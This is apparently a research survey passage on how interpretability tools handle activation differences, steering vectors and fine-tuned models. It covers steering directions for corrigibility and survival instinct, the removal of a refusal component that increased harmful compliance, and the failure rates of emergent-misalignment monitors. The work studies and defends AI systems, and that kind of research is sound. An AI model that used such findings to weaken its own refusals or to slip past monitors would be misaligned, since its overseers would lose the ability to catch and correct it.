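In a Patchscope, the later layers receive $\delta$ without the shared component $m$. The experimenter can choose the length of the inserted vector. In the method that Petrowitsch and colleagues reproduce, it is $\lambda$ times as long as a typical activation. They had no language model to choose $\lambda$, so they kept all 30 values at each of five positions, which gave 150 readings for a single model. No value of $\lambda$ restores $m$. Inserting $m+\lambda\delta$ would, and so would patching in $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately and subtracting the two sets of token scores. The second option is cleaner, but it gives up the amplification that made the difference attractive.

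Activation oracles and NLAs both fix the length themselves. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, apply NLAs to differences between models, and give the training reward for a description whose reconstruction is $\hat z$ as

$$-2\,\big(1-\cos(z,\hat z)\big),$$

which depends on direction alone. A difference 1% as long as an activation and one just as long as the activation produce the same input if they point the same way, and hence the same distribution of descriptions. Consider a fine-tuned model that differs from the original only by rounding error. Its $\delta$ is minute and points nowhere in particular, but rescaling turns it into a full-sized vector, and the verbalizer will write a fluent paragraph about it. The only difference that cannot mislead anyone in this way is one of exactly zero, for which the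 formula is undefined.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues have encouraging evidence about sign. They tested NLAs for four models on word analogies, combining activations as in king − man + woman. When the activations were read at the word's own token, the descriptions named the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. But that combination has two plus signs and one minus sign, so the shared component $m$ survives ($m-m+m=m$) and the verbalizer received something close to an ordinary activation. A difference between two models has one plus and one minus, so $m$ mostly cancels. The analogy results therefore show that an NLA can handle subtraction, but not that it can handle a missing mean.

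An auditor can instead describe $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately and compare the texts. Both inputs are then ordinary activations, but the texts can't be subtracted as vectors can, and if the difference is small, the two descriptions may be indistinguishable. Any description of $\delta$ should be accompanied by the length of $\delta$ relative to a typical activation, which is easy to compute and which the description cannot include.

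| Tool | What breaks on a difference | Algebraic repair |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The offset and threshold no longer apply; the weights are a filter, not the concept's direction | Yes: use $w^\top\delta$ as a change in score, and interpret the mean difference instead of $w$ |
| Logit lens | Normalisation erases length; any part of $\delta$ along $h$ produces spurious tokens | Yes: subtract the scores of the two activations |
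| Tuned lens | The constant dominates small inputs; normalisation erases length; the fit is weak where activations rarely vary | Partly: drop the constant and take the scale from a real activation |
| SAE | Biases offset a mean that is missing; negative coefficients vanish or reappear on opposed latents; rare latents vanish from averages | Yes: encode every activation first, then average and subtract, at the cost of extra reconstruction error |
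| Jacobian lens | Effects that vary with context cancel; large differences exceed the linear range; normalisation erases length | Partly: inner products restore scale, but nothing restores what averaging removed |
| Patchscope | The shared mean is missing and the length is arbitrary | Partly: patch both activations and subtract the scores, which loses the amplification |
| Activation oracle, NLA | Faint and strong differences look alike; the shared mean is missing | None: give the relative length of $\delta$ alongside the text |

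## Controlled decompositions of mean-difference directions

Nobody knows the true decomposition of a steering vector, so it is hard to check the list of latents an SAE gives for it. Researchers have worked around this by using cases where they know part of the answer. A vector of zeros contains no concepts, so the SAE should list no latents for it. A latent that fires on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones should have a negative coefficient in the positive-minus-negative difference. If a list captures what matters about a steering vector, the sum of its latents should still steer the model.

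### Steering vectors that stopped steering

The earliest of these tests used steering. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* described experiments on two steering vectors for OpenAI's GPT-2 XL. One was the activation on "Anger" minus the activation on "Calm". The other came from the sentences "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The team counted how many steered continuations used angry or wedding-related words, and measured how much steering damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text.

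In the anger experiment, the most active latent on the word "Anger" was clearly about anger, and adding its direction alone gave a better trade-off between the two measures than adding the full steering vector. But the encoder's input here was an ordinary activation, so the result is little evidence about how the encoder handles differences between activations.

The wedding vector was harder to decompose. Many of its latents were readable, but a lot of these concerned single words such as "talk" and "about", or the spaces that the team had added to make the two sentences equally long. A vector built only from the latents that looked relevant on the positive sentence steered much worse than the original. Steering improved drastically when the team also subtracted the three to five strongest latents that were active only on the negative sentence. The first three seemed to relate to the word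 "constantly", and the team could not explain why subtracting them helped so much.

*Extracting SAE task features for ICL* (2024) reports a similar problem with task vectors. A task vector in this sense is the average activation at the arrow in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", not the weight difference of the same name. Adding it at the arrow of a prompt with no examples makes the model perform the task. The researchers passed task vectors for Phi-3 Mini through an SAE and steered with the reconstructions. Much of the effect disappeared, including almost all of it for English-to-Spanish translation. The encoder returned about 100 latents per vector. Some were related to the task, but most of these ranked below latents that fire on nearly all text or on repeated patterns.

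This kind of task vector is an average with nothing subtracted, so it still contains the component that all activations share. The missing mean that causes problems for mean-difference directions therefore can't explain this failure. The researchers suspected that the failure occurs because an average over many prompts and tokens doesn't resemble any single activation, though SAEs also lose some information on ordinary inputs.

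### A steering vector and a vector of zeros

To explain these results, Mayne and colleagues built a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They used 340 multiple-choice questions about changes to an AI system, such as whether the model consents to being made less helpful to free users from now on. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the corrigible answer and once by the letter of the other answer, with A and B assigned at random. They averaged the difference between the activations at the two letters over 290 questions and kept the other 50 to measure how well the vector steered. The vector steered best at layer 14, so they decomposed the one from that layer, using a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 latents.

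They then gave the encoder a vector of zeros. Four of its five strongest latents were also among the five strongest for the corrigibility vector, with similar values. They repeated the comparison for six more behaviours:

| Input to the encoder | Latent 4888 | Latent 15603 | Negative latents among the 100 largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of zeros | 89.06 | 35.94 | – |
| Corrigibility | 95.04 | 36.34 | 58 |
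| Sycophancy | 90.90 | 36.69 | 56 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 90.59 | 34.35 | 50 |
| Hallucination | 81.73 | 32.63 | 55 |
| Short-sighted reward seeking | 99.70 | 41.11 | 51 |
| Refusal | 101.77 | 41.35 | 47 |
| Survival instinct | 91.37 | 36.46 | 44 |

The values in the first two columns come almost entirely from the encoder bias, so their similarity is not evidence that sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct are mostly the same thing. Scaling the corrigibility vector up to the length of an ordinary activation did not help, as expected from the algebra. The cause can't be the use of a dictionary from the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one, since a vector of zeros doesn't come from either model.

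The zero vector's scores also allow a rough correction. When a latent is active on both inputs, subtracting its score on the zero vector leaves the steering vector's own contribution. For corrigibility, this reduces latent 4888 from 95.04 to 5.98 and latent 15603 from 36.34 to 0.40. Latent 12695 scores 22.64 on the corrigibility vector and at most 10.74, the fifth-highest score, on the zero vector, so at least 11.9 must come from the steering vector. The original list therefore did contain some information about corrigibility, but it was in third place and nothing distinguished it from the artefacts around it.

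To study the sign problem, Mayne and colleagues encoded the positive and negative prompts separately. Of the latents active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the negative ones. Latents with no connection to corrigibility would also split about evenly, so this figure does not show that half of the vector's meaning is negative. The counts in the table's last column, all between 44 and 58, have the same weakness. They show how much of a signed list the encoder cannot express, but not how much of that missing part matters. The wedding experiment is more direct evidence that the missing part can matter, though it concerns a single vector.

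For example, latent 14004 fired strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones, but its coefficient in the decomposition of the steering vector was zero. Latent 3517, which points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.82), rarely fired on either set but had a positive coefficient.

Whether latent 3517 counts as spurious depends on what the direct decomposition is compared with. Mayne and colleagues compared it with the difference between separate encodings, which they say is not a ground truth either. Latent 3517 was nearly inactive on both sets of prompts, but saying that the steering vector subtracts latent 14004 rather than adding 3517 is only the more natural interpretation, since the answer can change with the activation.

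### Keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder

The bias and the thresholds belong to the SAE's encoder, so one repair is to keep the decoder's dictionary, discard the encoder and search for the coefficients directly. Google DeepMind did this with an existing algorithm called gradient pursuit. With $v$ for the vector to decompose, $d_i$ for the direction of latent $i$ and $a_i$ for its coefficient, the search starts with every coefficient at zero and repeats three steps:

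1. Compute what is still unexplained, $r = v - \sum_i a_i d_i$, and add the latent with the largest inner product $d_i^\top r$ to the list.
2. Let $g_i = d_i^\top r$ for latents on the list and zero for the rest. Set $c = \sum_i g_i d_i$ and compute the best step size, $\eta = c^\top r / c^\top c$.
3. Replace each $a_i$ with $\max(0,\; a_i + \eta g_i)$.

The researcher limits the length of the list by choosing how many rounds the search runs. On ordinary activations, the search recovered more of the model's performance than the SAE's own encoder did with the same number of latents. The two methods' coefficients were similar for strongly active latents but hardly matched for weakly active ones.

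Gradient pursuit solves the bias problem, because a vector of zeros has an inner product of zero with every latent, so no latent is selected. The sign problem remains, because the third step removes negative coefficients. Suppose that a vector is $-2$ times the direction of latent 14004. The best single latent with a positive coefficient is 3517, which is the wrong latent but still gives a fairly good reconstruction, accounting for $0.82^2$, or 67%, of the vector's squared length.

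Negative coefficients are easy to allow. The first step then looks for the largest inner product regardless of sign, and the third step keeps whatever value it gets. In this example the search would find latent 14004 immediately. But if the vector instead adds one unit of 3517 and subtracts one unit of 14004, its inner products with the two latents are $1.82$ and $-1.82$, and either latent alone accounts for 91% of the squared length. A short list would include only one of them, and the reconstruction error would be the same whichever it included. For that reason, Mayne and colleagues consider this the more fundamental of the two problems.

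Gradient pursuit had a different weakness on task vectors. In *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, it first picked latents that fire on almost everything, in some cases about 30 of them before any that concerned the task. The cause is presumably the shared component again. A task vector still contains this large component, so the latents that describe it have the largest inner products with the task vector. Mean-difference directions should have less of this problem.

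Results on steering vectors from Phi-3 Mini varied widely with the behaviour. For refusal, gradient pursuit rebuilt the direction from only two latents, both apparently related to refusing and one of them mostly active on apologies. Removing the rebuilt direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals better than removing the original, without lowering the model's score on a general-knowledge test. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting the averages ranked the same two latents highest, which is encouraging because the two methods make different errors. However, the original direction wasn't a mean difference, since it came from the weights of a copy of the model edited to stop it refusing. It may also have been a poor refusal direction, which would make it easy to improve on. The evaluation used 100 prompts, and the result got worse with either more or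 fewer latents.

Sycophancy did not decompose as well. The three latents chosen for the Phi-3 vector seemed to respond to answers (some of them wrong), repeated phrases, and completed multiple-choice questions. The rebuilt vector steered less effectively than the original but, unlike the original, did not produce gibberish at high strengths. In two Gemma models, no small set of latents reproduced the steering. The multiple-choice latent is suspect because both sides of the difference were answers to such questions, so the format should have cancelled.

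### Choosing coefficients by their effect

Gradient pursuit looks for latents that add up to the vector. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* went on to look for latents that do the vector's job. The method encodes the task vector in the usual way, takes the resulting coefficients as a starting point, and adjusts them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \mathrm{NLL}\Big(\text{model steered with } \textstyle\sum_i a_i d_i\Big) + \lambda\,\|a\|_1.$$

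The first term measures how little probability the steered model assigns to the correct answers on prompts that contain no examples of the task. The second penalises long lists of latents. For Phi-3 Mini, this reduced the list from roughly 100 latents to between 8 and 15, and the shorter list worked at least as well as the original task vector.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) named the method task vector cleaning and tested it on Phi-3 and three Gemma models. Cleaning removed 50% to 80% of the active latents while keeping the effect on the task, and it nearly always outperformed gradient pursuit. The remaining latents also fire in fitting places in ordinary text. For example, one from the antonym vector fires on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second half of the pair. Steering with one such latent usually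 improved performance on its own task without affecting unrelated tasks. This is good evidence that the model uses these latents to perform the tasks.

The cleaned decomposition is weaker evidence about what the original task vector contained. On whole-sentence translation, the cleaned version of a word-translation vector reached a loss of 14.7, compared with 18.1 for the original. An exact decomposition can't outperform the vector it decomposes, so cleaning must have changed the vector. The write-up of the method's first version rates its faithfulness to the original vector as low. Cleaning also still depends on the encoder, because the search starts from the encoder's list, and random starting points did not work.

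The method also needs a loss to minimise. For antonyms the right answers are known, but an auditor trying to learn what an unfamiliar direction does has no right answers to optimise for. For the Taboo models, the auditor would already have to know the secret word.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also compared two ways of computing the starting coefficients. One encodes each activation and then averages the results, which is the order the algebra supports, and the other averages the activations and then encodes the mean. The two performed about equally well, which suggests that averaging before encoding does limited damage, at least for activations that all come from the same token in prompts for the same task. However, the later optimisation may have removed some of the difference.

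### Encoding the prompts before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the coefficients, which deals with both the bias and sign problems. They added that researchers should show that the new vector steers like the original before treating it as an explanation of the original.

Google DeepMind had already run a small version of this test on the wedding vector. The team passed both sentences through the SAE and used the difference between the two reconstructions, without selecting any latents. This vector was noticeably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. So the latents captured most of what made the original vector work, but some of it was in the reconstruction errors.

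Later researchers used the idea mainly to build new steering vectors. *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) encodes pairs of prompts and keeps the latents whose differences vary least from pair to pair. It treats latents that are consistently active only on the negative prompts as the opposite direction. *SAE-SSV* (2025) starts from the difference between the average encodings of two classes, restricts it to the most informative latents, and trains it further. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of steering methods for image models, includes both ordinary mean differences and mean differences between SAE encodings. Successful steering would not meet the condition that Mayne and colleagues set, because a new vector can steer well without resembling the old one.

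The meaning of a negative coefficient is also unclear. SAE training never uses one, so the reverse of a latent's direction need not represent anything. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested this by steering with combinations of latents whose coefficients were all positive, mixed, or all negative. In Gemma models, positive combinations turned off latents that had been active before, mainly in the early and middle layers, while mixed and negative ones rarely did. The paper interprets this as evidence that these latents carry their meaning mostly in the positive direction, although other models behaved differently. In Gemma, a coefficient of −5 on a latent for directness is probably best read as "less directness than in the other prompts", not as "evasiveness".

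Other methods use signed coefficients by design. *AbsTopK* (2025) trains SAEs whose latents can take negative values, so one latent can represent two opposite concepts. The paper reports better reconstruction and interpretability across four language models. Opposed pairs such as 3517 and 14004 might then merge into one latent, but that would require a new dictionary, because existing collections such as Gemma Scope were not trained this way. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) keeps a non-negative encoder for ordinary inputs but builds steering directions from signed combinations of dictionary entries selected without the encoder. It warns that a useful combination does not show that any one latent stands for a single meaningful concept.

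### Opposite components in one vector

A mean-difference direction can contain parts with opposing effects. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) built an "unsafe" direction for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B by subtracting activations on safe responses from activations on very harmful ones. Steering with this direction left compliance with harmful requests at or below its normal level in three of the four combinations of model and layer.

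To find out why, they trained a small SAE on individual differences between activations, then labelled each latent by steering with it and describing how the responses changed. In both models, some latents made the model call the request illegal or leave out the details. These latents had non-negative coefficients, so the unsafe direction seemed to include a push towards refusing, plausibly because discussions of harmful acts often mention that the acts are illegal.

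Hiramatsu and colleagues then removed a refusal component from the unsafe direction and steered with the rest. They scored the responses on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how much a model helps with harmful requests.

| Model and layer | No steering | Full unsafe direction | Refusal component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
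| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The first row is hard to explain if the refusal component was only an artefact of the decomposition. The middle two rows show modest gains, and the last gives no evidence that the component is more than an artefact. Where several refusal components were available, the researchers chose among them on a separate set of prompts, so picking the best result afterwards did not inflate the scores. This kind of test is more convincing than a readable label because it checks a prediction about behaviour that could have failed.

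### One behaviour, several decompositions

The most detailed comparison between methods also concerns refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied how Qwen3-1.7B responds to factual questions it cannot answer. The model sometimes refuses, usually with an opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", and sometimes confidently gives a wrong answer. Kazei trained a probe to distinguish 147 refusals from 402 wrong answers using the activation just before the first word of the response, and took the probe's weights as the refusal direction. The mean difference had a cosine of 0.46 with that direction and mixed the refusal opening with words about the present, such as "current" and "currently". The refusals and wrong answers evidently differed in subject matter as well as in behaviour.

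Kazei ranked the 32,768 latents of a public dictionary in three ways: by encoding the refusal direction, by comparing that direction with each latent's own direction, and by subtracting the average encoding of the wrong answers from that of the refusals. Only latent 2191 was in the top eight in all three rankings. The logit lens maps its direction to "as" and the Chinese equivalents. Kazei added this direction, at about half the length of a typical activation, to the activations for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. The most likely first word became a refusal opening in all 30 cases.

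Agreement between the three rankings does not always show that a latent causes the behaviour. Latent 14034 was in the top twenty of all three and fired on 97% of refusals. Its direction corresponds to words like "Sorry" and "Oops", but none of the 60 responses Kazei generated while pushing along that direction opened with such a word. The latent accompanies refusals in this model but doesn't make it apologise, and encoding before subtracting cannot distinguish these two roles.

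This fits what Arad and colleagues found when they sampled latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They scored each latent on how well its logit-lens tokens matched the text that activates it and how strongly amplifying it promoted those tokens in the output. Few latents scored high on both. Early-layer latents mostly tracked the input, late-layer latents mostly affected the output, and middle-layer latents tended to score low on both measures. Layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, where Mayne and colleagues worked, is just past the middle of the model's 26 layers. Even if a list of latents there is correct, their labels could poorly describe what the steering vector does.

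Kazei also tried adding a direction to real activations in increasing amounts and encoding the results. This keeps the shared component in place and lets coefficients fall as well as rise. It also shows how a vector affects particular activations, which is arguably what someone steering with it wants to know. As Kazei pushed the 402 wrong-answer activations along the probe's direction, the coefficient of latent 2191 grew steadily, while that of a latent for formal, deferential wording rose and then fell. When the push was almost as long as the activation, the overlap between the active latents and the original set was only 0.36 (1 would mean no change), so no single list of latents describes the vector at every strength.

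The dictionary limits all these rankings. It came from the base version of the model and recovered only about half of the variance in the activations of the version Kazei studied. Something important for refusal could be in the other half, where none of the methods would find it.

Steering tests can help rule out decompositions, especially with good controls. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, builds refusal directions by averaging the directions of selected latents, and compares them with equally large random sets of latents and with random vectors. A decomposition that steers no better than these controls has lost whatever made the original direction work. Passing the test is much less informative. Kazei compared the probe's direction, the direction of latent 2191, and a third direction optimised to produce refusal openings. They were between 50 and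 81 degrees apart, so their decompositions would look different, yet each could turn most of the wrong answers into responses with a refusal opening. With the probe's direction and that of latent 2191, about three in ten of the responses went on to be actual refusals. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without steering, produced refusals 37% of the time.

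## Measurements of tools carried over to fine-tuned models

An activation from a fine-tuned model is an easier test for a tool than a mean-difference direction. It has the usual length and shared component, and researchers can directly measure how well a tool built for the original model reconstructs it. Most reconstruction scores are good, but they are averages over everything an activation contains, and fine-tuning often changes only a small part of that.

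### SAEs moved from base models to chat models

In 2024, researchers trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three small open models, then swapped them. On the chat version of Mistral 7B, the base model's SAE explained 60.9% of the variance, compared with 69.2% for the chat model's own SAE. It also used more latents per token, 126 instead of 101. Using the base model's SAE instead of the chat model's had little effect on the model's predictions. When the researchers replaced the real activations with reconstructions, the prediction loss was 1.80 with the base model's SAE and 1.78 with the chat model's, compared with 1.70 with no replacement.

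Explained variance and prediction loss can rank two SAEs differently. On the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the SAE trained on the base model explained much less variance than the one trained on the chat model (59.2% against 76.1%), but it gave a lower prediction loss.

All these figures exclude the less than 1% of tokens whose activations have extremely large norms, mostly line breaks and the marker that opens a text. The base SAEs could not reconstruct these activations on the chat models. Including them lowers the base SAE's score on the Mistral chat model from 60.9% to 32.2%. On Qwen, the score falls to −160%, far worse than always returning the average activation. Briefly training the SAEs further on chat activations recovered most of the loss.

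On Gemma v1 2B, the swap failed even without the outliers. The base SAE scored −1,499% on the chat model, and its reconstructions raised the prediction loss from 3.13 to 10.12. The researchers attributed this to an unusually large difference between the two versions' weights.

A base-model SAE could do worse on a chat model because the model has changed or because the text is different. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes using SAEs trained on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. Switching the base model's input from pretraining text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations on the same kind of text added only another 2% to 3%, so most of the loss came from the change in text. On the chat models, the base-model SAEs were about 9%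 worse than SAEs trained on those models, even though the latter SAEs had seen only a quarter as much data.

A loss of 2% or 3% can mean that the SAE captures nothing that fine-tuning added. Suppose fine-tuning gives a model a new behaviour that accounts for 3% of the variance in its activations, and the old dictionary has no latent for it. The SAE could miss the behaviour completely and its score would fall by only 3%.

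Galichin and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison. They selected the tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9, between 13% and 17% of tokens depending on the depth, and computed

$$\mathrm{ER}=\frac{\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|h^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}\|^2},$$

where $\hat h^{\text{chat}}$ is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation. A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the dictionary must capture some of what changed. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. This is real evidence of transfer, but it also means that the SAE's squared error was 30% to 70% as large as the entire change, on the tokens where the change was largest. On the other tokens the denominator is smaller, so the ratio is probably worse.

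They also studied the refusal of harmful requests, a behavior that chat training adds. They computed a refusal direction for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as a mean difference between harmful and harmless requests. Then they picked the 64 base-SAE latents whose coefficients rose most on harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them with non-negative weights to match the direction as closely as possible. The best match had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounted for about 26% of that direction's squared length.

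Yet this partial copy had much of the original direction's effect. Removing it from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the full direction did. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time. Latents chosen in the same way from the base model's activations had much weaker effects, and the two sets shared only 5 of their 64 latents. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly makes existing features activate in new situations. The evidence supports this for refusal. Judging by the reconstruction score alone, a reader would have thought most of the direction was missing, and only the intervention showed that the missing part mattered little for this behaviour.

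### Activation shift and natural language autoencoders

The transfer experiment by Blasi Núñez and colleagues asks how the loss depends on how far fine-tuning moved the activations. They took NLAs trained on four original models and applied them to 20 Taboo models built from each. The inputs were ten neutral sentences and ten prompts that tried to extract the secret word, and they read activations at four points in each prompt. Their measure of movement, the activation shift, is

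$$\mathrm{shift}=\frac{\tfrac1d\,\|N(h^{\text{ft}})-N(h^{\text{base}})\|^2}{\sigma^2}=\frac{2\,\big(1-\cos(h^{\text{ft}},h^{\text{base}})\big)}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $N$ rescales an activation to length $\sqrt d$, and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance, per entry, between the original model's rescaled activations on neutral prompts and their mean. A shift of 0 means that the direction of the activation has not changed. A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved it about as far as a typical neutral activation lies from the average one. (Two unrelated neutral activations would be about 2 apart on this scale, since each has its own deviation from the average.)

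| Original model | Taboo prompts: median shift | Taboo prompts: mean change in variance explained | Neutral prompts: median shift | Neutral prompts: mean change in variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | 0.177 | −0.075 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | 0.101 | +0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | 0.088 | +0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | 0.097 | +0.045 |

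Three of the four NLAs lost little or nothing. Four other light fine-tunes of Qwen, three trained on harmful advice and one on a more human conversational style, also showed no significant change. The Llama NLA's score fell a lot on the Taboo prompts, but it had started higher, and even its worst results were comparable to the Qwen NLA's on the original Qwen model. The original NLA was unusable only on Qwen2.5-Coder, which Qwen's developers had trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code.

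The shift also gives a rough idea of what total failure would look like. Imagine an NLA that ignored fine-tuning altogether and reconstructed every activation as though it came from the original model. Its usual errors would remain, and the whole movement from $h^{\text{base}}$ to $h^{\text{ft}}$ would be added to them. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

$$\Delta\mathrm{FVE}\approx-\,\mathrm{shift},$$

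where FVE is the fraction of variance explained. By this standard, Llama's loss of 0.309 against a shift of 0.720 is bad but well short of total failure, and Gemma 3 27B did well to lose 0.045 against a shift of 0.516. On neutral prompts, though, an NLA that ignored fine-tuning completely would lose only about 0.09 to 0.18. It would be easy to dismiss a loss of that size as minor, so neutral prompts are a weak test.

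Blasi Núñez and colleagues also compared shift and loss for individual activations. For Llama the two were closely related (a correlation of −0.74), and the score fell by 0.28 for each unit of shift. For the Gemma models it fell by at most 0.10 per unit, and for Qwen there was no relationship. The shift therefore can't predict the loss by itself. It measures how far an activation moved, but not whether it moved towards something the NLA can describe. If fine-tuning makes a model's activations resemble those of any model discussing a guessing game, similar ones were probably in the NLA's training data. The same amount of movement in an unfamiliar direction could be much more damaging. The shift also leaves out changes in the activations' length, because $N$ fixes it. None of this explains why the Llama NLA is so much more fragile than the others, though it may have had more detail to lose.

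Qwen's improvement is odd, since the NLA had no training on the Taboo models. This may be because $\sigma^2$ always comes from the original model. If fine-tuning made activations more alike, they would be easier to reconstruct and the score would rise, even if the descriptions left out everything new. The secret word is only one part of the shift, and a description can reconstruct the activation well without mentioning it.

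### Stable activations, unstable latents

In the experiments so far, the activations often changed a lot. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports a case where the activations barely seem to change but the latents do. Chopra fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. At intervals during training, Chopra ran held-out examples through the model and encoded the activations with public SAEs fitted to the model before this fine-tuning.

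The cosine similarity between the activations before and after fine-tuning never fell below 0.960. The similarity between their latent coefficients was much lower, especially late in the model. After training on logical inference, the latent similarity was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22, where the raw activations still had a similarity of 0.960. These latent figures come from the largest dictionary, with 262,144 latents, but smaller ones showed the same pattern. Chopra interprets the results as substantial changes in meaning that the stable activations hide and the SAE reveals.

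Part of this must be right, because a cosine of 0.96 still leaves room for a large change in the part of an activation that depends on the text. It corresponds to a change about 28% as long as the activation. Suppose the component that all activations share makes up 90% of an activation's squared length. The part that depends on the text is then only about 32% as long as the whole activation, so the change is nearly as large as that part. If the change is at right angles to both parts, removing the shared component lowers the cosine from 0.96 to about 0.75, a difference that can be measured without an SAE.

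The rest of the drop may be due to the encoder's thresholds. If a latent has a threshold of 4 and fine-tuning lowers its score from 4.2 to 3.9, a change of 7%, its coefficient goes from 4.2 to zero. A large dictionary is also likely to contain groups of very similar latents, and a small change can switch one off and a near-duplicate on. The cosine between the latent coefficients before and after fine-tuning then falls sharply, while the reconstruction and its meaning stay almost the same. If this explanation is right, any change of the same size would have altered the latents about as much.

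A control with random perturbations would distinguish the two explanations. For each token, a researcher would add to the original activation a random vector of the same length as the real change, encode the result, and compute the same cosine. If random changes also lower the cosine to about 0.56, the drop reflects the encoder's sensitivity and reveals little about fine-tuning. If the cosine stays near 0.9, fine-tuning must have moved the activations along directions that the latents are particularly sensitive to. The random vectors should vary in the same directions as real activations, because uniform noise might lie mostly in directions that few latents respond to. Swapping the real changes between tokens would be a stricter control, because it keeps their typical directions and removes only their link to the text. Chopra reports no such control.

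Chopra did push the original activations along the main directions of the fine-tuning change and count which latents switched on or off, again without random directions for comparison. The conclusion that safety training disrupts early layers more than late ones depends on a count of 30 switched latents at layer 7 against 10 at layer 22. But Chopra collected the ten most frequently switched latents for every direction with unusually many switches, so the totals reflect only the number of directions that qualified, which was three at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

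*Feature Drift* also lacks this control. On the tokens that changed most, Galichin and colleagues found that the sets of latents active in the chat and base models overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.5 (where 1 is identical). They argue that fine-tuning must have reassigned the latents, since the reconstructions were still good. But reconstructions would also stay good if near-duplicate latents had replaced one another. The refusal experiment is stronger evidence for their view because it tested what the latents do.

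### Frozen dictionaries for monitoring and auditing

A dictionary fit on the original model could also warn of problems during fine-tuning, if it can still describe the changed model. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations at the last token, and used that average to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the actual rate was above 6%.

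Their own monitor projected the average onto seven fixed directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Each direction was a mean difference taken from the original model. A regression fitted on checkpoints from other training datasets then predicted a rate from the changes in these projections. This monitor missed 1.8% of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. Versions that used an SAE trained on the original model missed 31.8% to 41.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

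The comparison put the SAE at a disadvantage. It had only 256 latents for activations with around 4,000 entries, and it was trained for a few seconds on a small sample. It also encoded the average of 115 activations. Averaging before encoding can erase latents that fire on only a few prompts, whereas projections onto fixed directions are the same in either order. Nghiem and colleagues did not try encoding each prompt first, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the averaging and how much from the small dictionary. The encoding did discard useful information, since a regression that used only the length of the average activation change missed fewer dangerous checkpoints (24.0%) and had far fewer false alarms.

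In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained each model on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on the safe answers moved the seven projections 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but the monitor's predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Distance alone was therefore not enough to distinguish harmful fine-tuning from fine-tuning in general, and the direction of the movement evidently helps.

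The monitor's cut-off transferred less well than its directions. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the monitor to fully fine-tuned models instead of models with low-rank updates, it still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones more than 90% of the time. But it missed about 22% of the dangerous ones because its cut-off no longer suited the new pattern of change. A random-forest version calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibrating it on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Recalibration did not make the monitor comparably reliable when the model was already misaligned at the start of training.

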